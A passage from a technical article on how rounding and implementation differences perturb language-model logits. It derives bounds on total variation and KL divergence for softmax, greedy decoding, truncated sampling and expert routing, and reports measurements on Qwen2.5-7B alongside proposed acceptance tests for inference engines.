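Two tokens are enough to reach this limit. Suppose the first token's logit is 0.25 below the second's at temperature 1, and the perturbation raises the first by 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged. The span is 0.5, and the first token's probability rises from 0.438 to 0.562. This change is exactly tanh(0.125), or about 0.124. Any tighter inequality must therefore use more information than the span and the temperature.

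Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, derive the same limit from geometry. They measure how far apart two distributions are with the Hilbert distance, which is the largest value of ln(q(v)/p(v)) minus the smallest. Their theorem covers any pair of distributions, not only softmax distributions. For two softmax distributions the Hilbert distance equals S, because the log-ratio of token v is δ_v minus a constant that all tokens share. A developer with complete lists of probabilities from both programs can therefore compute S without seeing any logits.

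For KL the limit S²/8 isn't quite the exact worst case. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, give the largest possible value as

S/(e^S − 1) + ln((e^S − 1)/S) − 1.

At S = 0.5 this gives 0.0311, and the simpler formula gives 0.0313. At S = 4 the values are 1.67 and 2, and at S = 8 they are 4.9 and 8. The simpler formula is accurate enough for the perturbations that rounding usually causes.

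Harrison and Manurangsi work on differential privacy, the study of how to publish results without revealing much about any one person's data. One of its tools, the exponential mechanism, scores the possible outputs and picks one at random with softmax probabilities. Changing one person's record shifts the scores slightly, and bounding the ratio of each output's probabilities before and after the change ensures that an observer learns little about that person from the output. Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Approximation*, trace the ratio bound to McSherry and Talwar's analysis of this mechanism. Replacing scores with logits and a changed record with a changed implementation gives the third inequality of the lemma.

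### Which norm the Lipschitz constant refers to

A better-known result about softmax looks very similar. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that at temperature 1

‖q − p‖ ≤ ½ ‖ε‖

when both sides use the same p-norm, for every such norm. The family includes the sum of absolute entries, the Euclidean norm and the maximum norm. At temperature T the constant becomes 1/(2T).

Nair's proof starts from the Jacobian of softmax. A token's own logit changes its probability at the rate p_v(1 − p_v), and the logit of another token u changes it at the rate −p_v p_u. The absolute values in row v sum to 2p_v(1 − p_v), which is at most ½. The largest such sum over the rows of a matrix is its Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm, and the largest over the columns is its constant in the sum norm. The Jacobian is symmetric, so both constants are at most ½, and an interpolation inequality extends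 this bound to the norms in between. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* has a shorter proof for the Euclidean norm. The most the Jacobian can stretch a vector of length 1 is the largest variance, under p, of the entries of such a vector. Any two entries a and b satisfy (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) ≤ 2, and the variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, so it is at most 2/4 = ½.

Many earlier papers used other constants. Nair lists nine that take the Euclidean constant to be 1, which is valid but twice as large as necessary. Another paper reported ¼, which is too small. If two tokens each have probability ½ and their logits move by +0.001 and −0.001, their probabilities move by +0.0005 and −0.0005, which is half as much. A token's probability changes at a rate of at most ¼ when only its own logit moves, but here both logits move. Nair also perturbed the scores inside the attention layers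 of two language models on 100 prompts from a question-answering dataset. The largest ratios of output change to score change were 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B, so real models reach inputs where the constant ½ is nearly exact.

If two tokens each have probability 0.5 and their logits change by +0.1 and −0.1, their probabilities become about 0.55 and 0.45, so TV is about 0.05. The constant ½ therefore does not bound the sum of the absolute changes in probability by ½‖ε‖∞. That bound would make TV at most ¼‖ε‖∞, which is 0.025 here.

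The maximum-norm theorem limits the change in each probability separately, but TV depends on the sum of these changes. If a thousand tokens are equally likely, and half of the logits rise by 0.1 while the other half fall by 0.1, TV is about 0.05 even though each probability moves by only about 0.0001. Adding up the separate limits gives a valid bound on TV, but it introduces a factor that grows with the vocabulary. In the earlier example of 152,064 logits that each move up or down by 0.1, the resulting bound is TV ≤ 3,802, which is vacuous because TV is at most 1. Starting from the sum norm or the Euclidean norm gives the same bound.

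Bounding TV takes a mixed-norm Lipschitz constant, which measures changes in the logits by the maximum norm and changes in the probabilities by the sum of their absolute values. Epasto and colleagues define Lipschitz constants with one distance for inputs and another for outputs, which covers this case. For softmax the constant is 1/T. TV is half the sum of absolute changes, so it is at most ‖ε‖∞/(2T), as in the lemma. In the example with 152,064 logits, this gives TV ≤ 0.05.

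The span version is the strongest of these results, because the constant ½ follows from it in the three most common norms (at temperature 1):

- **Maximum norm.** No single probability can change by more than TV, which is at most ½‖ε‖∞.
- **Sum norm.** The absolute changes add up to twice TV, which is at most half the span, and the span is at most the sum of the absolute entries of ε.
- **Euclidean norm.** The changes in probability sum to zero, so their Euclidean length is at most √2 times TV. The span is at most √2 times the Euclidean norm of ε, and the two factors of √2 turn the constant ¼ into ½.

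The same step as before, (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), gives span ≤ √2‖ε‖₂, where ‖ε‖₂ is the Euclidean norm. The KL limit at temperature 1 then becomes KL ≤ ‖ε‖₂²/4. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) prove this KL limit directly in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, because they adapt a model by adding one fixed vector to its logits at every step and need to know how far this moves the distribution. Their proof treats the KL divergence as the gap between a convex function and its tangent, and limits that gap using the fact that the function's curvature is at most ½.

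Their version gives the same limit as the span when only two logits change, by equal and opposite amounts, but a much looser one when every logit changes a little. In the same example, its limit on KL is 380, while the span of 0.2 gives a limit of 0.005. Rounding errors affect every logit, so the span is the better measure for comparing implementations.

Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so a maximum-norm bound on KL can subtract any constant from the logit differences. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) subtracts the mean difference and bounds KL by half the square of the largest absolute difference that remains. The mean isn't always the best choice. If one logit in a large vocabulary rises by 1 and the rest stay the same, the mean is almost zero and the bound is about ½. Subtracting the midpoint of the smallest and largest differences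 leaves a maximum of half the span, and the bound drops to ⅛.

### Why confident predictions barely move

At temperature 1, a logit change with a span of 0.5 can move the probabilities of two nearly equally likely tokens by 0.124. The effect is much smaller when one token has probability 0.99 and a single alternative has 0.01. Raising the leading token's logit by 0.5 then increases its probability to 0.9939, a change of 0.0039, while lowering the logit by 0.5 reduces the probability to 0.9836, a change of 0.0064. The lemma's bound is 0.124 whatever the starting probabilities, which here is about 20 to 30 times the actual change.

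The path argument explains the difference. If ε is small, the probabilities hardly change along the line, and the rates at its starting point describe the whole move:

- TV ≈ half the mean absolute deviation of ε/T under p
- KL ≈ half the variance of ε/T under p

Both formulas weight each token's logit difference by the probability the model gives that token. For two tokens with probabilities P and 1 − P, they become P(1 − P)S for TV and ½P(1 − P)S² for KL. The product P(1 − P) is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and 0.0099 when P is 0.99. For the pair with P = 0.99, the estimated TV is therefore 0.005, which is between the two exact values. The estimated KL is 0.0012, while the exact values are 0.0011 and 0.0015 and the lemma's limit is 0.031.

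The same weighting explains why a large vocabulary makes the lemma loose. Suppose, as a rough model of rounding, that the 152,064 entries of ε are independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. Their span is about 9σ, so the lemma limits TV to about 2.2σ at temperature 1. For an even pair that holds all the probability, TV averages only about 0.28σ, because only the errors on those two tokens matter and the extreme errors almost always fall on other tokens. TV is smaller still when the model is confident. Measurements on a real model also show a large gap between the bound and the actual TV.

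The first-order formulas are inaccurate when an unlikely token's logit changes a lot. If a token with probability one in a billion gains 5 on its logit while the others stay fixed, the first-order estimate of TV is 5 in a billion, but the true value is about 147 in a billion. The tanh bound is 0.85, which is too loose to be useful here.

Knowing the probability of the top token gives a tighter bound that is still valid. Cohen and Fausti derive the largest possible TV when one of the two distributions is known. They expect this knowledge to help little when there are many outcomes, because some group of outcomes will probably have a total probability near the worst value, just under one half. A confident language model is an exception, because if its top token has probability 0.99, every group of tokens has a total probability of at most 0.01 or at least 0.99.

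For a top-token probability P of at least exp(S/2)/(1 + exp(S/2)), their formula becomes

TV ≤ P(1 − P)(e^S − 1) / (1 + (1 − P)(e^S − 1)) ≤ (1 − P)(e^S − 1).

With S = 0.5, the condition is P ≥ 0.562, and the sharper form bounds TV by 0.055 at P = 0.9, 0.0064 at P = 0.99 and 0.00065 at P = 0.999. These bounds hold for any perturbation with that span, however it is distributed over the vocabulary. The only extra measurement required is the top token's probability under one of the two programs.

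The ratio bound does not tighten in the same way. When the logit of the token with probability 0.99 falls by 0.5, the alternative's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.0164, a factor of 1.64. This is close to the lemma's upper bound of e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, even though TV is only 0.0064. A rare token's log-probability can therefore be wrong by nearly S when the distribution as a whole barely changes, which matters for reinforcement learning methods that divide one program's probabilities by the other's.

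### Lower temperatures

Temperature affects the lemma's bounds only through S = span/T, so halving the temperature doubles S. For small S, this doubles the bound on TV and quadruples the bound on KL. The table keeps the span at 0.5, and its last column is for the same confident pair, whose logits are 4.6 apart and whose leading token's logit falls by 0.5.

| Temperature | S | Limit on TV, tanh(S/4) | Limit on KL, S²/8 | Largest probability ratio, e^S | Actual TV for the confident pair |
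|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.124 | 0.031 | 1.65 | 0.0064 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.177 | 0.064 | 2.04 | 0.0015 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.125 | 2.72 | 0.00018 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.555 | 0.78 | 12.2 | about 1 in a billion |

As the temperature falls, the limits loosen but the confident pair becomes more stable. A lower temperature magnifies both the 0.5 perturbation and the lead of 4.6, and the larger lead puts the leading token's probability so close to 1 that the perturbation barely changes it.

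For the pair that reaches the tanh limit, TV instead rises as the temperature falls. Its logits are 0.25 apart before the perturbation and 0.25 apart in the other direction afterwards. The worst-case gap is half the span at every temperature, so this pair reaches the limit in every row. At temperature 0.1, the probability of its initially leading token falls from 0.92 to 0.08, a TV of 0.85. At 0.05, the TV is 0.987. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing one token before the perturbation and the other after it approaches 1, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds in the limit.

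## The bounds measured on one language model

Wu and Xu tested the softmax lemma on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 28 layers and 152,064 logits. They formatted the first 500 questions of TruthfulQA as chat messages and recorded every logit for the first token of each answer, at temperature 1. The median prompt is 40 tokens long, and the longest is 78.

Wu and Xu compared eight implementations with a reference, which ran the model in FP32 with the Hugging Face Transformers library. Five of the eight used the same library with a different number format, a different version of the attention code, or both. The other three used vLLM, an engine for serving many users at once, in FP16 or BF16. All nine used the same weights and input tokens, so only the programs and their arithmetic could make the logits differ. When Wu and Xu reran 25 of the prompts, each implementation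 reproduced its own logits exactly, so the differences between implementations are not random noise.

The table compares four of the Transformers implementations with the reference. For the FP8 row, Wu and Xu rounded the weights of every linear layer to FP8 but calculated in BF16. Eager attention rounds an intermediate matrix to the working format, while the other rows use fused attention, which does not. The limit on TV is half the largest logit difference, which is the simplest form of the lemma.

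| Implementation | Mean largest logit difference | Mean limit on TV | Mean TV | Mean KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.0012 | 0.000011 |
| BF16 | 0.257 | 0.129 | 0.010 | 0.00080 |
| FP8 weights | 0.974 | 0.487 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| BF16, eager attention | 2.07 | 1.03 | 0.071 | 0.067 |

BF16's unit roundoff is eight times that of FP16, and it moves the logits about eight times as far. The layer-by-layer error sums are proportional to the unit roundoff, so they give the correct ratio even though their absolute values are far too high. TV also grows about eightfold, while KL grows about 70-fold because for small changes it scales with the square of the logit difference. FP8's unit roundoff is 16 times that of BF16, but it moves the logits less than four times as far, probably because only the weights use the coarser format.

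The TV on a single prompt can be much larger than the mean. The largest for BF16 is 0.092, nine times the mean. With eager attention in BF16 the largest is 0.93, so the two implementations' output distributions barely overlap on that prompt.

### One change at a time

Moving a model from a research library to a server usually changes several things at once. Wu and Xu split the total logit difference into a sum of terms by passing through intermediate implementations, each of which changes one thing. They also measured each change separately.

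| What changes | From | To | Mean largest logit difference | Mean TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | FP32 | FP16 | 0.033 | 0.0012 |
| Number format | FP32 | BF16 | 0.257 | 0.0101 |
| Engine, in BF16 | Transformers | vLLM, one prompt at a time | 0.277 | 0.0116 |
| Batch size, in BF16 | vLLM, 1 prompt | vLLM, 50 prompts | 0.278 | 0.0110 |
| Weights | BF16 | FP8 | 0.991 | 0.0365 |
| Attention code, in FP32 | Eager | Fused | 0.00006 | 0.000003 |
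| Attention code, in BF16 | Eager | Fused | 2.08 | 0.0718 |

The choice of attention code has almost no effect in FP32 but the largest effect of all in BF16, because the eager version has an extra rounding step that matters only when the format is coarse.

In BF16, changing the engine or the batch size moves the logits about as far as switching from FP32 to BF16 does. Each BF16 implementation that uses fused attention differs from the FP32 reference by about 0.26, but in a different direction, so changing the engine replaces one error of this size with another. If the errors of two such implementations were unrelated, their logits would differ by about 1.4 times 0.26, or 0.36. The measured difference is 0.277, so the two implementations probably share part of their error.

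For the same reason, a developer can't estimate the total difference by adding the differences from each step. Going from FP32 on Transformers to BF16 on vLLM with batches of 50 takes three steps, with mean differences of 0.257, 0.277 and 0.278. By the triangle inequality, the total is at most their sum, 0.81. The measured total is 0.264, about a third of that.

### How much slack the lemma has

Wu and Xu checked the lemma on 14 pairs of implementations, including those in the two tables, which makes 7,000 comparisons over the 500 prompts. They found no violation of the limits on TV or KL. They had already proved the lemma, so a violation would have meant a bug in the measuring code or a mistake in the proof. The comparisons are more useful for showing how far the limits exceed the real changes. Mean TV is about 7 percent of the mean limit, and this percentage is nearly the same in every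 row of the first table. With eager attention in BF16, the mean limit on TV is 1.03, which is vacuous because TV cannot exceed 1, while the measured TV is 0.071. With fused attention in BF16, the limit on KL averages at least 0.033, about 40 times the measured 0.0008.

Wu and Xu attribute the gap to the size of the vocabulary and the concentration of probability on a few tokens, and the two effects can be roughly separated using their figures. In BF16 the logit difference has a mean Euclidean length of 17.7, which is a typical change of 0.045 in each of the 152,064 logits. The largest change, 0.257, is nearly six times bigger and usually belongs to a token that the model would almost never choose. Using the typical change instead of the largest one in the lemma would lower the limit from 0.129 to 0.023. The measured TV of 0.010 is about half of that, mainly because one token often holds most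 of the probability.

The same pattern appears in a smaller model, TinyLlama-1.1B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on this model and found that each logit typically changed by about 0.026. They also note that the largest change comes mostly from outlying tokens, which are rarely among the top two candidates.

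Taking the model's confidence into account tightens the bound on TV by a factor of about 2.5, but leaves it five times the measured average. The median margin in Wu and Xu's experiment is 2.31, which gives the top token a probability of 0.91 if only two tokens are plausible. At the average BF16 logit difference, the sharper bound for a known top-token probability is about 0.052, compared with 0.129 for the original bound. The sharper bound is still loose because it uses the largest logit change anywhere in the vocabulary.

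### Other models, engines and formats

All these figures come from one model, one type of GPU and the first token of answers to short questions. Wu and Xu warn that longer contexts, later tokens, other models and other hardware may behave differently.

Quantizing the weights changes some models much more than others. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares quantized models with their BF16 versions. In the same 8-bit format, TV was 0.006 for Mistral-7B, 0.017 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.046 for Teuken-7B. In a 4-bit format, it was 0.030, 0.215 and 0.560, respectively. The three models are of similar size, but the 4-bit TV was almost 20 times as large for Teuken-7B as for Mistral-7B. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points in all six cases, so a benchmark average would not have shown most of the change.

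The effect of batching looks more consistent. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) scored the same texts repeatedly with Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM, in batches of 256, while the other texts in each batch kept changing. The probabilities had a relative standard deviation of 1.9 percent. This implies an average TV of at most about 0.013 between two runs, and Wu and Xu measured 0.011 for their change of batch size. Under the same conditions, SGLang, another engine, returned identical probabilities every time.

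One result on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct conflicts with Wu and Xu's data. Using the Transformers library, they found that the top-ranked first token differed from FP32's on 3 of 500 prompts in FP16 and on 9 in BF16, so the two 16-bit formats can disagree with each other on at most 12. Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on other prompts and found that the outputs diverged at the first token every time. They hypothesize that training left this model unusually sensitive to the format. But rounding differences as small as those Wu and Xu measured are unlikely to change the first token on every prompt. One of the programs may instead have failed outright, for example because some values exceeded FP16's range. Comparing the full logits would help to settle this.

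Engines can also differ in ways unrelated to rounding. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five engines with Transformers on five models, using FP16 and one prompt at a time. Before the outputs diverged, the error in the top token's log-probability was mostly below 0.01. This fits Wu and Xu's FP16 results, since a logit difference of 0.033 can change a log-probability by at most 0.066. Benchmark scores still differed by up to 16.6 points between engines. Pape and colleagues traced much of the largest gaps to hidden default settings. Ollama added an extra token to the start of the prompt and, by default, penalized repeated words. Turning off only the penalty raised one model's score on a set of maths problems by 11.67 points.

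Bounds on rounding error do not cover changes to the prompt or the decoding rule. A developer should therefore check that both programs receive identical tokens and use identical settings before interpreting any difference in the logits.

### Using the measures as acceptance tests

A developer can turn these measures into a test that a new implementation must pass before it serves users. Wu and Xu call such a test a kernel contract. The name follows a practice in software engineering in which programmers state in advance what each component guarantees. Each clause of a contract specifies four things:

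- **Metric:** a quantity to measure, such as the mean KL.
- **Threshold:** the largest acceptable value. Some clauses also have a budget, which is the share of prompts that may exceed the threshold.
- **Slices:** the groups of inputs on which to check the clause separately.
- **Action on failure:** log the problem, send the affected prompts to a more precise implementation, or return all traffic to the reference.

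Wu and Xu recommend checking a new implementation offline first, then on copies of live requests, and then on a small fraction of real traffic. Their experiment covers the offline stage.

One clause in their contract limits the ratio of the two programs' probabilities for a token. For each prompt, they average the absolute logarithm of this ratio over the tokens that the new implementation might produce. A value of 0.05 means the probabilities typically differ by about 5 percent. At most 15 percent of the prompts in any slice may exceed 0.05. The slices are the full set of 500 prompts, 129 on high-stakes subjects such as health and law, 79 of at least 45 tokens, and 62 with a margin below 0.5. The table gives the share of prompts over the threshold.

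| Implementation | All prompts | High-stakes | Long | Low-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FP16 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| vLLM, BF16, batches of 50 | 9.4% | 13.2% | 15.2% | 27.4% |
| vLLM, BF16, one prompt at a time | 11.2% | 13.2% | 10.1% | 32.3% |
| Transformers, BF16 | 11.4% | 16.3% | 19.0% | 33.9% |

The three BF16 implementations exceed the threshold on 47, 56 and 57 of all the prompts, within the budget of 75. On the 62 low-margin prompts they exceed it 17, 20 and 21 times, over the budget of 9. The overall check could not have caught this, because even if all 62 low-margin prompts exceeded the threshold and no others did, the overall rate would be 12.4 percent, which is within the budget.

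Low-margin prompts fail more often because the same logit change moves their probabilities further. If two tokens are nearly tied and hold all the probability, the average log-ratio reaches 0.05 when the gap between their logits changes by about 0.1. At the median margin of 2.31, the gap has to change by about 0.3. A small logit change can also alter the top token, but only on low-margin prompts.

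Under the contract, the prompts affected by this failure go to vLLM in FP16, which met every clause on every slice. In this experiment FP16 was also slightly faster than BF16 on vLLM, so the developer could use it for every prompt. FP8 weights and eager attention in BF16 both exceeded the contract's limit of 0.002 on mean KL, so the contract required a return to the FP32 reference.

Some of these pass/fail results could change with a few prompts because the slices are small. On long prompts, vLLM in BF16 with batches of 50 failed at 15.2 percent, or 12 of 79 prompts, and with 11 prompts it would have passed. The low-margin results exceed the budget by enough that a few prompts would not change them.

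### Choosing what to limit

Wu and Xu advise developers to limit TV and KL directly instead of relying only on a limit on the logits. To guarantee a KL of at most 0.002 through the lemma, a developer would have to keep the largest logit difference below about 0.063. BF16 on Transformers averages 0.257 and would fail that limit, although its measured KL of 0.0008 is less than half of what the contract allows. The contract also limits the 95th percentile of the largest logit difference to 0.50, but a difference of 0.50 guarantees only that TV is at most 0.25 and KL at most 0.125. Anyone who has both sets of logits can calculate the actual TV and KL with almost no extra computation.

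When an engine discards unlikely tokens before sampling, KL becomes infinite if one program gives zero probability to a token that the other can produce. TV stays finite, so Price and colleagues prefer it. They also found that developers need to measure probabilities with the same code that generates the text. SGLang's separate interface for scoring finished text gave zero probability to at least one token in 37 percent of the texts that SGLang had just generated.

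The developer still has to choose the thresholds, and the strictest choice is to allow no difference. *Vosti* (2026) applies this test to vLLM and SGLang by comparing every bit of the logits as the batch or processing order changes. On Llama-3.1-8B, some of the engines' deterministic modes gave identical logits in every comparison, but the results depended on the model and the attention code.

Other methods estimate how much difference rounding normally causes. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) runs a trusted program twice, the second time with inputs perturbed by about one rounding error, and bases its thresholds on how far the intermediate results move. It detected 14 bugs in a framework for training models on many GPUs, three of them previously unknown. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a similar idea for outside auditors, who compare a provider's logits with a full-precision reference.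 If the provider ran the claimed model, the distances should follow the distribution that numerical error alone produces.

Passing a limit on KL doesn't make one implementation better than another. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, measured KL and benchmark scores for 28 quantized versions of one model and 41 of another. Over all versions, a higher KL went with a lower score, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant. They explain this with an identity:

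score of the quantized model = score of the original + V(2f − 1)/N.

N is the number of questions, V is the number that exactly one of the two models answers correctly, and f is the share of those V questions that the quantized model answers correctly. If N is 1,000 and V is 100, the score stays the same at f = 0.5 and falls by 2 points at f = 0.4. Among the near-original versions, KL correlated strongly with V for the first model (0.94) and moderately for the second (0.55), but it had no reliable relationship with f.

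These near-original versions had KL values of up to 0.064 for one model and 0.027 for the other, far above the limit of 0.002 in Wu and Xu's contract. Nikolić and colleagues measured KL on encyclopedia text, not on the first token of chat answers, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that such a strict limit will reject some implementations that score as well as the reference. The limit is reasonable if the aim is to preserve behaviour, but a developer who mainly cares about the score would also need to run the benchmark.

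## Greedy decoding, truncated sampling and expert routing

The softmax lemma works because sampling probabilities at a temperature above zero vary smoothly with the logits. Many systems also make discrete choices, such as always taking the top-scoring token, discarding unlikely tokens before sampling, or selecting which parts of the network process each token. If two candidates are almost tied, a tiny perturbation can reverse the choice, and the output then jumps by an amount that does not shrink with the perturbation. No finite Lipschitz constant holds across such a jump, so these cases need other guarantees.

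### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding always generates the token with the highest logit. It is the zero-temperature limit of softmax sampling, where the lemma's bound on TV reaches 1, the largest value TV can take. Each program puts all its probability on one token, so TV is 0 if the two programs agree and 1 if they don't.

Wu and Xu replace the bound with a condition on the margin, written γ here. The top token cannot change while span(ε) is smaller than γ. To see why, let v be program A's top token and u any other token. Program B's lead of v over u is

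(z_v + ε_v) − (z_u + ε_u) = (z_v − z_u) + (ε_v − ε_u) ≥ γ − span(ε).

The first bracket is at least γ by the definition of the margin, and two entries of ε never differ by more than the span. So if the span is below γ, v also leads every other token under program B. For example, with logits of 10.4 and 10.0, changes of −0.15 and +0.15 have a span of 0.3 and leave a lead of 0.1, while changes of −0.25 and +0.25 have a span of 0.5 and reverse the order.

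This condition does not depend on temperature, and the two programs can swap roles, as in the lemma. A server with an upper bound on the span can therefore check its own margin and confirm the token without running the reference program.

Wu and Xu grouped their 500 prompts by the margin under the FP32 reference. The table gives the share of prompts in each group whose top token changed, for the implementations with fused attention.

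| Implementation | Margin below 0.25 (39 prompts) | 0.25 to 0.50 (23) | 0.50 to 1.00 (62) | 1.00 or more (376) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, Transformers or vLLM | 7.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BF16, vLLM, one prompt at a time | 15.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BF16, vLLM, batches of 50 | 17.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BF16, Transformers | 23.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FP8 weights, Transformers | 38.5% | 17.4% | 4.8% | 0% |

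In FP16 and BF16, the only prompts that changed were among the 39 of 500 with a margin below 0.25. Each rate within that group is based on 3 to 9 changed prompts, so the ranking of the BF16 implementations could easily differ on another sample. FP8 weights moved the logits further and also changed prompts with larger margins. Eager attention in BF16 produced the largest logit differences and changed 10 of the 376 prompts with margins of at least 1.

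The condition is conservative. In BF16 the largest logit difference averages 0.257, so the span could be as large as about 0.5, yet the greedy token did not change for any prompt with a margin between 0.25 and 0.50. As with the TV bound, the largest logit changes usually fall on tokens that have no chance of being chosen.

Some margins are exactly zero. BF16 logits fall on a grid with steps of 0.0625 to 0.25, so the two highest can be equal (Felicio, 2026, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*). Across 54 combinations of model and text, such ties occurred at a median of 1.16 percent of greedy steps and a maximum of 6.21 percent. The margin condition can't guarantee that the chosen token stays the same at these steps. Computing the final logits in FP32 removes most of the ties.

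Wu and Xu suggest that a server could monitor the margin during generation and send low-margin steps to a more precise implementation. In their test, BF16 on Transformers kept the span below 1 on at least 95 percent of prompts. A server that used 1 as its threshold could accept the 376 prompts with larger margins and recheck the other 124.

### From margins to a share of changed prompts

A limit on the logits also limits how many prompts can change. If the span stays below s on every prompt, only prompts with margins below s can change their top token. On Wu and Xu's prompts, this gives:

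| Largest logit difference stays below | Span stays below | Share of prompts that can change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 7.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 12.4% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 24.8% |

If some prompts exceed the limit on the span, their share must be added to the bound. For BF16 on Transformers, adding 5 percent to the last row gives a bound of 29.8 percent. The measured share was 1.8 percent, so the bound is loose but not vacuous.

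Felicio proves a similar result using probabilities. Suppose the top token changes from i to j, and let δ be program A's probability for i minus its probability for j. Program B gives j at least as much probability as i, so the probability that i loses and the probability that j gains must together cover δ. Neither can exceed TV, so TV is at least δ/2. Let F(h) be the share of positions where the two leading probabilities differ by less than h. For any h,

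share of changed top tokens ≤ F(h) + 2 × (mean TV)/h.

If 10 percent of positions have a probability gap below 0.2 and the mean TV is 0.01, the limit is 0.10 + 0.10, or 20 percent. Felicio checked the inequality on 2.76 million changed tokens and found no violation. The measured share was typically about 16 percent of the limit.

In the same experiments, Felicio compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or deliberately perturbed versions of them and found that the share of top tokens that changed was nearly equal to the mean total variation (TV) distance. The median ratio of the two was 1.05, and 95 percent of the ratios lay between 0.89 and 1.29.

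A simplified model shows why the ratio should be near one. Suppose only two tokens compete, logit margins are spread evenly with a share ρ of positions per unit of margin, and the perturbation shifts each margin by d, up or down. Half of the shifts favour the runner-up, and these change the top token wherever the margin is below d, so the top token changes at a share ρd/2 of positions. The TV at each position is about P(1 − P)d, where P is the top token's probability. P(1 − P) integrates to ½ over all margins, so the mean TV is also ρd/2.

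Real models differ from this picture in two ways that roughly cancel. Small margins are more common than large ones, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the leading pair contribute to TV, which lowers it. The pattern is therefore an observation about current models and can fail, as it did on Python code, where the median ratio for Mistral-Nemo-12B was 0.91.

Wu and Xu's larger perturbations fit the pattern. FP8 weights changed 4.4 percent of top tokens, 1.2 times the mean TV, and eager attention in BF16 changed 7.4 percent, 1.04 times the mean TV. The ratio for ordinary BF16 was 1.8, but it is based on only 9 changed prompts.

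### Truncated sampling

Many servers sample from a shortened list of tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a cut-off c. In both cases the server rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose program A gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the cumulative cut-off is 0.90. The first two tokens reach the cut-off, so program A samples them with probabilities 0.556 and 0.444 and never produces the third. Program B computes 0.4999, 0.40 and 0.1001. Its first two probabilities add up to 0.8999, so it samples from all three tokens. The TV between the truncated distributions is 0.10. The span of the logit difference is only about 0.0012, so the softmax lemma would limit TV to 0.0003 if neither program truncated.

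The KL from B to A is infinite because A never produces the third token, while the KL from A to B is 0.105.

The original guarantee returns if both programs keep the same tokens. For top-k, the argument for greedy decoding applies to the boundary of the list, so the kept tokens stay the same while the span is smaller than the gap between the kth and the (k+1)th logit. For top-p, three conditions are enough:

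- The gap between the logits of the last kept and the first discarded token exceeds the span.
- The kept tokens' total probability exceeds the cut-off by at least the TV between the full distributions.
- Without the last kept token, the total falls short of the cut-off by more than that TV.

In the example, the kept total equals the cut-off exactly, so the second condition fails for any nonzero TV. With a cut-off of 0.85, the total would exceed it by 0.05, and any perturbation with a span below 0.2 at temperature 1 would leave the list unchanged. When the list is unchanged, the softmax lemma applies to the kept tokens alone, so only their logit differences count towards the span, which usually makes it much smaller.

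Even when the lists differ, top-p limits the damage. Discarding tokens with total probability d and rescaling the rest moves a distribution by exactly d in TV, and top-p never discards more than 1 − c. Each program does this once, so by the triangle inequality

TV after truncation ≤ TV before truncation + 2(1 − c).

Top-p truncation with a cut-off of 0.95 adds at most 0.10 to the TV. Top-k truncation has no comparable limit, because greedy decoding is top-k with k = 1 and its TV can jump from 0 to 1. But if a near-tie changes only one of the k kept tokens, that token is the least likely of them, so the jump is at most 1/k.

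In reinforcement learning, where one program generates the text and another computes the updates, a larger mismatch arises if only one of them truncates. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveys training software, technical reports and published recipes. Of the 55 entries with disclosed sampling settings, 7 had an uncorrected mismatch in truncation or temperature. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two remedies. The generating program can record which tokens it kept, so that the training program can set the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, or the developer can turn truncation off.

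### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, the hard choice happens inside the network. Some layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores every expert. The layer then runs the k experts with the highest scores and sums their outputs, weighted by a softmax over those k scores.

Suppose a layer runs the two highest-scoring experts for each token. Expert 2 has a score of 3.000, expert 7 has 1.000 and expert 8 has 0.999. Raising expert 8's score by 0.002 replaces expert 7 with expert 8. Expert 7 had a weight of 0.12, so if the two experts' outputs differ by a vector of length 5, the layer's output jumps by about 0.6, which is 300 times the change in the score. If the scores of experts 7 and 8 had been 0.00001 apart, a change of 0.00002 would have produced the same jump, 30,000 times the change in the score.

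When two experts tie for the last of the k places, they have equal weight, and that weight is the smallest of the k. Swapping them therefore makes the layer's output jump by at most 1/k of the distance between the two experts' outputs. One swap should change the output less in models that run eight experts per token than in models that run one. Later layers turn this jump into a finite change in the logits, and the routing in those layers may also change.

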